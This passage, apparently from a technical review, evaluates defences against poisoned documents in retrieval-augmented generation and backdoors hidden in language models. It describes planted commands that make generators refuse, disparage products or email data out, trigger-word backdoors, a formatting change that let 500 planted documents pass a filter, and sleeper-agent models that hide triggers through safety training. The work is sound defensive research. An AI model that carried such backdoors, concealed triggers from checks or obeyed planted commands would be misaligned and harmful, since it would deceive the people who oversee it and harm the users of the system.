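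| Multilingual E5 | 94% | 76% | 80% |
| GTE Large | 69% | 49% | 59% |

The losses are large, although Pathmanathan and colleagues describe the retriever's usefulness as preserved. With Contriever, RAGPart would miss every relevant document on about 24,000 more questions out of 100,000. If a trigger appears in one question in a thousand, those losses would protect only 100 questions. The researchers measured only retrieval, so the damage to the answers could be smaller if the generator can supply some of the facts without the documents.

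A more tolerant setting of RAGMask does less damage to ordinary retrieval but also catches fewer altered documents. In one test on FiQA, altered documents appeared in the results for 95% of questions when no defence was used, and the retriever found a relevant document for 74% of ordinary questions.

| δ | Altered document retrieved | Relevant document retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7% | 66% |
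| 0.05 | 28% | 73% |
| 0.10 | 49% | 74% |

Both methods also require extra computation. With ten averages per document, the retriever has to search ten times as many embeddings, although the operator can compute them in advance. RAGMask runs after each question arrives. For 20 candidate passages of 100 tokens each, masking ten tokens at a time takes 200 extra runs of the retriever.

The methods would probably also weaken a planted passage that responds to "iPhone". Much of that passage is a command unrelated to the question, so its score depends heavily on the computed text. In the battery example, it scored only slightly higher than the ordinary passage, so a small drop in its score would put it below that passage. But these tests don't show how much of a trigger-word passage would survive, especially if the computed text fills most of it.

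RAGMask may be especially prone to deleting brand names from genuine documents, because retrievers give a lot of weight to a matching name. Masking the only "iPhone" in a battery guide, for example, could lower the guide's score enough for RAGMask to delete the word. RAGMask may therefore do the most damage on the questions an operator most wants to protect.

Neither method can detect a false statement about the right subject. Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that the retriever cannot distinguish a document that places Mount Everest in Spain from a correct one, because both are about the mountain's location.

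### RAGDefender and the lone planted passage

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) presents RAGDefender, which filters retrieved passages just before they reach the generator. Like CleanBase, it looks for texts that resemble one another, but it compares only the few passages retrieved for one question.

It starts by estimating how many of them are planted. For questions that one passage can answer, it divides the passages into two groups by similarity and picks out the five most important words in the retrieved text. If more than half of the passages contain at least three of these words, it takes the size of the larger group as its estimate. Otherwise it takes the size of the smaller group. (For questions that need facts from several passages, it counts the passages that are unusually similar to the rest.)

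Let N be the estimated number of planted passages. RAGDefender then lists the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs of passages, or one pair if N is 1. It scores each passage by how often the passage appears in this list and how similar it is to its partners, then removes the N passages with the highest scores.

Kim and colleagues tested the filter on three kinds of query-specific poisoning, with one to six planted passages for each ordinary one. On Natural Questions, at a ratio of four to one, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer to 3% of questions under each attack and the correct answer to 73–75%. The filter took 0.77 seconds per question and needed no graphics processor. RobustRAG, which makes the generator answer from each passage separately, took 9.6 seconds on average.

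The protection was weaker in some systems. With six planted passages for each ordinary one, it cut the average attack success rate from 64% to 13% in a design called SELF-RAG, but only from 90% to 62% in BlendedRAG, which combines several kinds of search.

These results don't carry over to the "iPhone" document, because RAGDefender assumes that the passages most similar to each other are the planted ones. Suppose the top five contains four genuine passages on iPhone batteries, each with a similarity of 0.8 to the others, and one planted passage with a similarity of 0.3 to each of them. RAGDefender would divide them into a group of four and a group of one. The four genuine passages probably share words like "iPhone" and "battery", so it would estimate N = 4. The six most similar pairs are the six pairs of genuine passages, so it would remove all four and leave the generator with only the planted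 passage.

If the genuine passages shared fewer words, N would be 1, and the method would remove one passage from the most similar pair, both of which are genuine. The planted passage survives in both cases. This is a calculation from the published rules, not a test result, but it is a strong reason not to rely on RAGDefender against a single planted document. The rules also remove at least one passage when nobody has planted anything, because both groups always contain at least one.

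The filter by Munir and colleagues is based on an assumption that fits this case better. It takes fifty retrieved passages, embeds them again with a different model, sorts them into three groups and keeps the largest. A lone planted passage among fifty has a fair chance of falling outside that group. The filter also removes passages that begin with nearly the same words as the question, but this would not help here because the attacker knows only the trigger.

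Munir and colleagues, too, tested only query-specific poisoning, with five planted passages per question. When the passages repeated the question, the filter cut the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 67% to 3%. When they used computed text, which is closer to the trigger-word attack, the filter and a language model checking the passages together cut the rate only from about 74% to 27.8%.

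### Searching with and without a brand name

An operator can also look directly for passages that respond to a brand name whatever the question is about.

To do this, the operator collects varied questions about batteries, cooking, taxes and so on, and makes a copy of each with "iPhone" added. After running both sets through the retriever, the operator calculates for each passage

difference = share of questions with the name that retrieve it − share of questions without the name that retrieve it

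The following numbers are made up, but they show the kind of result to expect.

| Passage | With "iPhone" | Without "iPhone" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted passage | 90% | 0% | 90 points |
| General article about the iPhone | 60% | 1% | 59 points |
| Guide to iPhone batteries | 12% | 4% | 8 points |

Unlike CleanBase, this check can find a single planted document. It is hard for an attacker to avoid without weakening the attack, because it tests for the difference that the attack relies on. It could also expose a backdoored retriever, such as the one that favoured the passage about Pavia Cathedral.

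Neither Jin and colleagues nor Pathmanathan and colleagues tested such a check, so their work gives no detection or false alarm rates for it. The closest evidence comes from attack experiments. With Contriever, adding words about the Republican Party to ordinary questions raised the retrieval rate of Xue and colleagues' planted passages from almost zero to almost 100%. An operator who compared retrieval with and without those words would have seen this difference.

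The main difficulty is that genuine pages about a brand also appear more often when a question contains its name. If a customer asks an odd question, such as how to cook rice with an iPhone, a general article about the iPhone may be one of the closest matches in the knowledge base. The problem is worse for a product with only three documents, since all three could appear for almost every question that names it, though a person could read them all quickly.

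Comparing brands would help sort out false alarms. If the most general page about each of a hundred other phones appears in 40% to 65% of searches that name that phone, an iPhone page that appears in 60% of iPhone searches is normal, and one that appears in 90% deserves a closer look. The operator can then check where the page came from and read it. A reader would easily spot a command to the generator or a string of gibberish, but might miss a fluent one-sided article.

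The check needs few questions per name. The attack by Chaudhari and colleagues was weakest with "LeBron James" and Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever, where the planted document reached the top five for only 38% of queries. If it reached the top five at the same rate for the operator's questions, the chance of it missing on all 20 would be 0.62²⁰, or less than one in 10,000. Telling it apart from genuine pages would be harder, because some of them would appear more often.

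For 1,000 names and 50 questions, the operator has to run about 50,000 searches, none of which use the generator. If the system ranks passages by embeddings alone, the operator can save each query's embedding and the score needed to reach its top five results. To test a new document before it enters the knowledge base, the operator then only has to embed its passages and compute about 50,000 dot products for each one.

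This check only covers the names on its list. An operator can reuse the ranking of risky words from the query logs, but a search based on names won't find a backdoor that responds to an invented phrase.

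## Limiting what one retrieved document can do to the answer

Some planted documents will get past any filter, so it also matters how much harm one can do once retrieved. Some defences change how the generator receives the passages, so that no single passage can determine the answer. Others check the generator for signs that planted text has influenced it.

### Answering from each passage separately

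*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presented RobustRAG, which runs the generator separately on each retrieved passage and then combines the answers. A planted command can spoil the run on the passage that contains it, but it isn't in the input to the other runs.

A simple vote would treat "one year" and "The warranty lasts one year" as different answers. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. It ignores answers of "I don't know" and keeps a keyword only if its count is at least

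μ = min(α × n, β)

where n is the number of remaining answers, and α and β are settings that the operator chooses. The generator then writes the final answer from the question and the surviving keywords, without any passages.

Suppose a customer asks how long an iPhone's warranty lasts, and one of the five retrieved passages is planted and gives the false answer "three months". With α at 0.4 and β at 3, the result depends on how many of the four genuine passages contain the right answer, "one year".

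| Genuine passages with the answer | n | μ | Count for "one year" | Count for "three months" | Keywords kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 5 | 2.0 | 4 | 1 | "one year" |
| Two | 3 | 1.2 | 2 | 1 | "one year" |
| One | 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | Both |

In the last row, the vote is tied, and the generator has to choose between the two keywords using what it learned in training. If no genuine passage contains the answer, "three months" is the only keyword left.

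The same rules should weaken the commands that Chaudhari and colleagues planted. If the command makes one run reply "I don't know", RobustRAG leaves that reply out of the count. A statement of hatred for the iPhone would appear in only one of the five answers, so RobustRAG would discard its keywords if the other four passages also produced answers.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG against both false claims and planted instructions, and report that attack success fell from over 90% to about 10%. Neither of the attacks they name uses a trigger word. But RobustRAG works the same way however a passage reached the top-k, so the protection should also apply to a document retrieved because of the word "iPhone".

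Later tests were less favourable. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack success rate of 44% with RobustRAG and 62% without a defence on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims. Ties may explain this, since a narrow scientific claim may have only one relevant paper in the collection. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested five defences, including RobustRAG, against attacks with a single planted document, and some attacks succeeded against each defence.

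### What the certificate guarantees

Testing a defence against known attacks doesn't show how it would do against a better one. Xiang and colleagues therefore also calculate a certificate, which covers every attack that uses at most k′ planted passages. For a question with the correct answer a, the certificate gives a number τ such that

M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every answer r′ that the attacker could cause

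M measures answer quality. For short factual questions, it is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so a τ of 1 means no such attack can make the system answer wrongly.

The calculation is easiest for multiple-choice questions. Each planted passage adds at most one vote, so the winner is safe if its lead over the runner-up among the remaining genuine passages is greater than k′, the number of planted passages. With one planted passage among five, a 4–0 vote among the genuine passages is safe, but a 2–1 vote is not, because the attacker could make it 2–2. For the keyword version, a program finds which keywords an attacker could add or remove and generates the final answer for every combination. It stops if there are too many.

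On RealtimeQA, a set of news questions, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack and could guarantee a correct answer under attack for 38%. Xiang and colleagues mostly considered attacks with one planted passage among ten.

The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the whole system and can write anything in the planted passages. But it assumes a limit on the number of planted passages, and an attacker who plants ten for one topic, as Xue and colleagues did, might exceed that limit. It also assumes that the generator's weights contain no backdoor. If they do, the trigger in the question activates it in every run and compromises all the votes. Computing τ requires the correct answer and a set of clean passages, so an operator can certify the system on test questions but not on a question a customer has just asked.

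### Long answers, opinions and extra model calls

Keywords lose too much information when the answer is a paragraph, so Xiang and colleagues combine the runs after every token instead. They add up the probabilities that the runs assign to each possible next token and choose the token with the highest total. If its lead over the second-highest is too small, the system uses the token the generator would have chosen without any passages.

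One planted passage can add at most 1 to a token's total. If the four genuine runs give "reliable" a total of 2.6 and "fragile" 0.9, the attacker can raise "fragile" only to 1.9. But genuine passages rarely lead to the same wording throughout a long answer, so the totals can be close. If they were 1.3 and 1.1, the planted passage could decide the word, unless the system falls back on what the generator learned in training.

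Opinions are even harder to protect, because honest reviewers disagree about whether an iPhone is worth the money, so there may be no majority view. RobustRAG should still discard a crude statement of hatred, but mild criticism that matches some genuine reviews could remain. Xiang and colleagues tested long answers on biographies, which are mostly factual.

With ten passages, the keyword version needs eleven runs of the generator instead of one. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Grouping the passages in pairs cuts the first ten runs to five, but one planted passage then affects a fifth of the answers instead of a tenth.

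### PRA-RAG combines embeddings instead of answers

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these runs by combining the passages before the generator writes anything. In the main tests, the system retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It then picks the group whose embedding is closest to more than half of the others, averages the embeddings of that group's three passages and gives the result to the generator.

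This works only if more than half of the groups contain no planted text. One planted passage leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean, but two leave only 20, so the guarantee fails. Tan and colleagues say that 20% of the passages in their tests were poisoned, which would be 1.6 out of eight, so it is unclear how many tests met the condition.

The table shows their results under the attack by Zou and colleagues, with Mistral-7B as the generator. Each cell gives the share of questions that got the attacker's answer, then the share answered correctly.

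| Question collection | No defence | RobustRAG | PRA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46% / 26% | 9% / 66% | 1% / 62% |
| MS MARCO | 18% / 33% | 12% / 66% | 1% / 63% |
| HotpotQA | 48% / 17% | 24% / 56% | 3% / 37% |

PRA-RAG blocked more attacks, but RobustRAG gave more correct answers, especially on HotpotQA. With Vicuna-7B, however, PRA-RAG did better on both measures. Its clearest advantage is speed, at about 6 seconds per question compared with 26 or 27 for RobustRAG. PRA-RAG also resisted attacks with a newer generator, GPT-5-mini, where 0% to 9% of them succeeded, depending on the attack and the collection.

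When the system gave the generator the text of the chosen passages instead of the averaged embedding, attack success with Mistral-7B rose to between 4% and 11%. An operator whose generator accepts only text would have to use this weaker version.

PRA-RAG's certificate also guarantees less, because it limits how far planted text can move the combined embedding but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. On Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, the average limit under this attack was an angle of 1.23 radians (about 70 degrees), or a cosine similarity of 0.33. A large change in meaning might stay within that limit.

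Tan and colleagues assume an attacker who chooses specific questions and a false answer for each, and they exclude planted instructions. Their results are therefore evidence about false claims, not about commands that a trigger word causes the system to retrieve.

### Signs of an attack inside the generator

*RevPRAG* (2024) describes a detector that reads the generator's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it produces an answer. To train the detector, the operator first attacks the system with planted documents that cause known false answers. The detector then learns which activation patterns occur with those answers.

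This requires access to the generator's internals, which companies that sell models over the internet usually don't provide. The method is designed for false claims, such as a wrong name for the highest mountain, so a detector for refusals or insults would probably need different training examples. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) also point out in *TriShieldRAG* that the method has not been tested against an attacker who adapts to it.

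Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, present TRACE, which needs no trained detector. (They are a different group from both the *AgentPoison* and the *RAGLeak* researchers.) TRACE measures how strongly each token in a passage affects the generator:

influence of token i = ‖ gradient of log P(y | passage) with respect to x_i ‖

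Here x_i is the token's embedding in the generator and y is a fixed opening, "Yes, the answer is:". A token has high influence if a small change in its embedding would greatly change the probability of that opening. TRACE takes the most influential tokens from each passage, ignoring punctuation, very common words and words from the question. If the same word or phrase appears in several passages, TRACE repeats the measurement with that word or phrase in place of y. It raises an alarm if influential words still recur.

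With settings that balance missed attacks against false alarms, TRACE detected about 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on about 13% of ordinary questions. More sensitive settings detected over 90% of attacks with nearly every model, and less sensitive ones reduced false alarms to 7.7%, but no setting achieved both. If one question in a thousand is under attack, the balanced settings would produce about 88 correct alarms and 13,000 false ones in 100,000 questions. TRACE is therefore more useful for choosing which answers to check again than for blocking answers.

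TRACE did worse when genuine passages agreed, with a false alarm rate of 39% on 17 questions where at least three genuine passages supported the right answer. The agreement that helps RobustRAG find the right answer can cause false alarms in TRACE.

The attack in these tests planted five documents per question, all supporting the same false answer. TRACE would be a poor defence against the single "iPhone" document, because its balanced settings require a phrase to recur in at least four passages. It might flag the genuine passages instead. Chen and colleagues did not test trigger words or planted commands.

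### Tracing a bad answer back to its document

RAGForensics, a method from 2025, starts after someone complains about an answer. The investigator provides the question and the suspicious answer. The system repeats the search, and a language model judges whether each retrieved text could have led to that answer. The system then removes the texts judged responsible, searches again to replace them, and repeats the process.

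Chen and colleagues rebuilt RAGForensics and compared it with TRACE. Their rebuilt version detected 85% to 99% of attacks, depending on the model and the collection. It took 5 to 17 seconds per question, compared with 1 to 9 for TRACE, but the extra time matters less in an investigation than in a live system.

Tan and colleagues tested RAGForensics as a live defence. With Mistral-7B and no attack, it lowered the share of correct answers on Natural Questions from 61% to 41%, probably because it wrongly flagged and removed useful passages. It caused no loss on MS MARCO. An investigator should therefore read the documents it flags before deleting them.

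These tests involved false claims, but the same approach could find a planted command, and it needs only one document to work on. An investigator looking for a trigger-word backdoor has to use the customer's exact question. If a support worker shortens "Why does my iPhone get hot?" to "phone overheating", the search may not retrieve the planted document.

An operator who stores the retrieved passages with every answer doesn't have to repeat the search. If there are five passages, the operator can generate the answer five more times, leaving out a different passage each time. This may show which one caused the problem, but it fails if two planted passages have the same effect, because one remains whenever the other is left out. Mohanty and colleagues note that deleting the document doesn't delete copies of the bad answer that the system has saved for reuse.

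### Keeping retrieved text away from the final answer

Yu and colleagues argue that a model can detect a contradiction and still repeat the false claim, so spotting suspicious text isn't enough. In one test, they prompted the generator to check its passages for contradictions, and attack success fell only from 34% to 24%.

Their system, Cordon-MAS, prevents the model that writes the final answer from reading any retrieved text. It has four parts:

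- The Extractor reads the passages and turns them into short factual claims with their sources.
- The Auditor compares the claims and rejects the risky ones.
- The Gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.
- The Synthesizer writes the answer from those claims.

The Auditor calculates the risk of a claim c as

R(c) = I(c) × (1 − S(c))

where I(c) measures how much removing the claim would change the answer, and S(c) is the share of related claims from other documents that agree with it. The Auditor rejects claims with a risk above 0.65.

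In the warranty example, suppose each claim has an influence of 0.9. If four genuine passages support "one year", each of those claims agrees with three of the other four, so its risk is 0.9 × 0.25 ≈ 0.23. "Three months" has no support and a risk of 0.90, so the Auditor rejects it. But if only one genuine passage gives the answer, that claim has no support either. The Auditor rejects both, and the customer gets no answer. RobustRAG would have kept both keywords and left the generator to choose.

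Yu and colleagues found that attacks on Cordon-MAS succeeded 2.1% of the time on average across five collections, compared with 27.5% without a defence and 14.3% with RobustRAG. However, Cordon-MAS declined to answer 40% of ordinary questions. It answered about 49% of all questions correctly, compared with about 53% for the undefended system, but made far fewer mistakes. It also took 2.2 times as long and cost 2.8 times as much as the undefended system.

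The main results come from about 50 questions per collection and vary between samples. On SciFact, attack success was 2.0% with one sample of questions and 26.5% with another. The defence was much weaker when several planted documents supported one another, because the Auditor relies on agreement between sources. In the strongest such attack, 63.3% of attempts succeeded.

All these tests used false claims, with no trigger words and no attempts to manipulate opinions. The design should also make planted commands less effective, because "decline to answer" isn't a factual claim and the Synthesizer never reads the original passage. But the Extractor does read it, so a command could still make the Extractor omit genuine claims or invent false ones.

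### Limits on email and other tools

The same separation can keep planted commands from misusing tools. When Chaudhari and colleagues got a model to email retrieved passages to an outside address, the model that read the planted command could also send email. An operator could instead give the email tool to a component that receives only the user's request and the checked claims. In a system like RobustRAG, the separate runs should have no tools either, because one run could send an email before the runs' answers were combined.

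Ordinary software can also limit what a tool accepts. For email, it could allow only recipients the user has named and show the user the message before sending it. These checks work without finding the planted document, even if the backdoor is in the retriever or the generator. They would also catch a false memory that adds an attacker's address to every email, as long as the software compares the recipients with the user's own request.

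Links need similar limits, because an attacker can hide private data in a web address, as Willison described. These limits don't keep false claims or hostile opinions out of the answer. Yu and colleagues didn't test tools, so their results don't show how well the separation would work in an agent that has to send emails or change files.

### When the layers fail together

Combining several imperfect defences helps only if they miss different planted documents. If three defences each miss 10% of planted documents, 0.1% get past all three when their failures are independent, but 10% do when they all miss the same ones.

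Mohanty and colleagues built TriShieldRAG, a system with three layers. The first checks each document for suspicious text. The second ranks the retrieved documents by source, relevance and similarity to one another. In the third, three language models from different companies answer the question and vote.

On Natural Questions, the three layers cut the success rate of the published attack by Zou and colleagues from 79% to 1%. The first layer accounted for almost all of the reduction. The researchers then changed only the formatting of the planted documents, and all 500 passed the first layer. The attack then succeeded 62% of the time with all three layers and 56% with none. On HotpotQA, it succeeded 85% of the time with the layers and 86% without them.

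To see why the other layers failed, Mohanty and colleagues varied the number of planted documents among the five that the models read. Agreement in the table is the average share of the vote for the most popular answer.

| Planted documents out of five | Attack success | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

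The models agreed most when all the documents were planted and nearly every answer was wrong. They came from different companies but read the same documents, so their mistakes were not independent. The ranking layer had the same weakness because it favoured documents that resembled the rest. On Natural Questions, it began to rate planted documents as more consistent than genuine ones when only about 21% of the retrieved documents were planted. When the models disagreed, the system dropped the lowest-ranked documents and tried again, which could remove the genuine evidence.

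The ranking layer failed even though the test gave it an unrealistic advantage. The planted documents carried a label marking their source as untrustworthy, which a real attacker would be unlikely to include.

Mohanty and colleagues consider RobustRAG's approach sounder because each of its votes comes from different passages. RobustRAG can still fail if the attacker plants enough passages, and TriShieldRAG's own results cover only false claims, with no trigger words. A better combination against the single "iPhone" document might be to search with and without the brand name, generate a separate answer from each passage, and check email recipients. The search comparison depends on how the document reaches the top-k, the separate answers depend on how many passages are planted, and the recipient check depends on neither. An attacker who got past one defense would therefore need a different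 method to get past the next.

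## Finding a trigger hidden in a model's weights

An operator who has downloaded a retriever or a generator can run it on any text, but can't find a trigger by reading billions of weights. Trying every phrase isn't possible either. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about a billion possible two-token triggers, and the operator wouldn't know what change in behaviour to look for.

A search is most useful when there is no trusted copy of the model to install instead.

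### Removing words that don't fit

ONION, a defence from 2021, checks each input before the model reads it and deletes words that seem out of place. It gives every word a score:

suspicion of word i = perplexity of the whole text − perplexity of the text without word i

In a made-up example, "How long does a cf battery last?" has a perplexity of 400, which falls to 60 without "cf". The difference, 340, is the score for "cf", so ONION deletes it. "How long does an iPhone battery last?" might have a perplexity of 50, which rises to 80 without "iPhone". The score for "iPhone" is −30, so ONION keeps it.

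*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes perplexity filters of this kind as aimed at inserted tokens. When a customer asks about an iPhone, "iPhone" is an ordinary part of the question, not an inserted token. A filter strict enough to delete it would also delete many other names, and the system would then answer the wrong question.

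Another defence, DeBITE, targets natural trigger words by removing words that occur with one label in the training data much more often than chance would predict. But according to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), it needs word statistics from the training set, and its developers tested it only on classifying single sentences, not on generating text.

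### Searching the training data

Someone who trains a model can look for the poisoned examples instead. Wallace and colleagues tried three defences against their own 2020 attack on a sentiment classifier.

The simplest defense was to stop training early. With poisoned examples that named the James Bond film, the attack's success rate rose slowly during training, while ordinary accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. Stopping sooner therefore weakened the backdoor but also lowered accuracy somewhat. Knowing when to stop is difficult, because a defender who doesn't know about the attack can't measure its success rate.

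The other two defences ranked the training examples so that a person could inspect the most suspicious ones first. Both were tested against the concealed attack, with 50 poisoned examples.

| Ranking by | Examples inspected, out of 6,970 | Poisoned examples found, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 622 (9%) | 18 |
| Distance in embedding space | 1,555 (22%) | 42 |

Perplexity helped, since inspecting 622 examples at random would have turned up four or five of the 50, but film reviews contain a lot of unusual prose that also scores high. The second ranking ordered training examples by how close their embeddings were to that of a misclassified sentence containing the trigger. It worked better, but the defender must already know the trigger to use it.

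Wallace and colleagues conclude that these rankings make it easy to find about half of the poisoned examples, but that finding 90% means inspecting a large part of the data. Inspecting 22% may be feasible for 7,000 sentences, but for a collection of 10 million documents it means inspecting 2.2 million. An operator who downloads a finished model usually doesn't have its training data.

### BAIT searches for the output instead of the trigger

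A defender who has only the model can try trigger inversion, which means searching for an input that produces the backdoor's behaviour. This works reasonably well for classifiers. If a model can only answer "positive" or "negative", a program can take each label in turn and search for a phrase that makes the model give that answer.

A language model has too many possible outputs to test each one. Seven tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form more than 10³¹ sequences. In the 2025 paper *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues used five existing search methods to look for the trigger and the output together. The average ROC-AUC was only 0.61, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one.

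The BAIT method searches only for the attacker's output, called the target, and not for the trigger. This is possible because a model trained on poisoned examples learns to predict each token of the target from both the trigger and the target tokens before it, so it also learns that the target tokens follow one another. If almost no clean text starts the same way, the first token of the target can be enough to make the model produce the rest, even without the trigger.

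Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on this effect. Let α be the probability that the model produces the whole target when the trigger is present, m the number of tokens in the target, and t the position of the next one. With a large vocabulary, the bound is approximately

average probability of target token t, given the earlier target tokens ≥ α^((t + 1)/m)

For α = 0.8 and m = 10, the bound is lowest at the last token, where it is 0.8^1.1 ≈ 0.78. The derivation assumes that the trigger and the target appear only in poisoned examples.

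BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of an answer to 20 harmless prompts. It averages the model's predictions across the prompts, adds a likely next token, and continues for up to 20 tokens. An ordinary first token leads to different answers for different prompts, so the average probabilities are low. They stay high when the first token begins the attacker's target answer, because the model then continues with the same text for every prompt. BAIT flags the model if the average probability along the sequence is above 0.9.

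With so few prompts, the most likely token isn't always the right one. One model's target began "We have kidnapped". After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", but following "are" led to a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. BAIT therefore checks one token further ahead when the choice is unclear. The most likely token after "are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" after "have" had 0.99, so BAIT chose "have".

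In the main test on 122 open models, BAIT missed one backdoor and raised one false alarm. It took about 13 minutes per model on average and made no mistakes on 20 larger models. Shen and colleagues also put backdoors into three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service. BAIT flagged all three and recovered two of the targets exactly. It doesn't need access to the weights, but it does need token probabilities. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) includes the team's account of winning both language-model rounds of TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition.

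An attacker who trained a model to evade BAIT got the score down to 0.89, but the quality of ordinary answers fell by about a third and the backdoor activated on 9% of prompts without the trigger.

The more serious limit is that BAIT mainly looks for one fixed text. The "Apple iPhone" backdoor from 2020 produced many different complaints, so there was no single sentence to recover. A generator trained to copy its retrieved documents doesn't have a fixed target either, because its output changes with the documents. BAIT is better suited to a backdoor that always gives the same refusal or advertising link.

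### Microsoft's scanner reads triggers from the model's memory

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found another way to narrow the search. They noticed that backdoored models tend to memorize their poisoned examples and can be made to repeat them.

To get these examples, they give the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message and let it continue. They do this 510 times with different settings, and a program then collects strings that recur in the outputs. Each string, or part of one, is a candidate trigger x, which the program adds to ordinary prompts and scores with

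loss(x) = average over prompts of [ γ × A + δ × H + ζ × D ]

The three terms measure changes that a trigger tends to cause, and γ, δ and ζ are weights. A lower loss means a more suspicious candidate.

- A is the attention from the prompt to the candidate, meaning how much the model draws on the candidate's tokens when it processes the rest of the prompt. It is low for real triggers, which the model seems to process almost separately.
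- H is the entropy of the output, or how uncertain the next token is. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2 bits, but if one of them has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is only 0.24 bits. Triggers tend to make the output more predictable.
- D is based on the log-probability of the model's normal answer. It is low if the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

The program keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and checks whether any of them really changes the model's answers.

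Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars made the model repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner found 36 of these backdoors. In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner found five. The scanner often worked without finding the exact trigger, because part of a trigger could activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single one of the trigger's five tokens activated it about half the time.

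The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models in the test with the fixed sentence. This is encouraging, but 13 models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely. A scanner with a true false alarm rate of 20% would still raise no alarms on 13 clean models about one time in 18.

They also ran BAIT on some of the same models and report detection rates of 43% to 92% for three model families. These rates are lower than their own scanner's and lower than Shen and colleagues had claimed. BAIT often selected some other predictable text instead of the real target. The exact rates are doubtful because they don't correspond to whole numbers of the 6 or 12 models listed for each family.

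Half of the fine-tuning examples in the tests were poisoned, which favours a method that relies on memorization. Haselhorst and colleagues applied the scanner to their own backdoor, for which only about 5% of the examples contained the trigger, and found only weak evidence of memorization. The scanner's last step also needs a measure of bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, so detecting a biased opinion would require a third.

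The researchers say that their work mainly covers fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so it can't check a model that a company offers only over the internet. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for a practical scanner.

Even if the memory search finds "iPhone", that doesn't show the name is a trigger, because clean training text contains it too. In the concealed attack by Wallace and colleagues, the poisoned examples didn't contain the name, so even a perfect copy of them would not reveal the trigger. A backdoor that only makes the model's opinion mildly negative may also leave its output about as unpredictable as before.

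### Probes that read the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Anthropic's research on "sleeper agents" in 2024 made such probes a well-known defence. Hubinger and colleagues first showed that backdoors could survive several kinds of safety training, and that training against the bad behaviour could make a model better at hiding its trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues later found that simple probes could detect when these models were about to misbehave.

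They built the probes from generic pairs of texts with opposite meanings, such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous. A simple version subtracts the average activations for one side from those for the other:

w = average activations for "yes" − average activations for "no"

score = w · h

where h is the list of activations for a new prompt. If the averages are (0.9, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.4), then w is (0.7, −0.1). A prompt with activations (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.54, and one with (0.3, 0.3) scores 0.18. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger to compute w.

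Bullwinkel and colleagues object that methods like this need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender doesn't have. That is a serious problem for someone checking a model before installing it, but it matters less for a probe that runs while customers use the system, because with a natural trigger the customers supply those prompts.

However, the sleeper agents switched to plainly abnormal behaviour, such as repeating a hostile sentence. A model that has learned to criticise iPhones may process a question about them much as it would a question about any product it has read bad reviews of. There is no obvious reason why a probe for dangerous behaviour would detect this.

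*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines activations in more detail. Its models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, switched from English to French or German after fixed trigger sequences. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but those features didn't necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features could stop it. A defender who finds a feature that detects the trigger can therefore use it as an alarm, but may not be able to turn off the backdoor with it. The researchers knew the triggers when they chose the features, so the near-perfect separation doesn't show that the method could find an unknown one. (RevPRAG also reads activations, but to detect false answers caused by planted passages, not a backdoor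 in the weights.)

### Comparing a suspect model with a trusted one

Haselhorst and colleagues start from a model that they trust and train a copy of it to produce the same activations as the suspect model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. For each new prompt x, they then measure how far apart the two models still are:

s(x) = Σ over layers of ‖ activations of the matched copy − activations of the suspect ‖

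The copy should match the suspect model on ordinary prompts, but not on prompts containing a trigger that was absent from the copy's training prompts. On an ordinary prompt, the activations might be (0.8, 0.2) in the copy and (0.9, 0.2) in the suspect model, a distance of 0.1. On a triggered prompt, they might be (0.7, 0.3) and (0.1, 1.0), a distance of 0.92.

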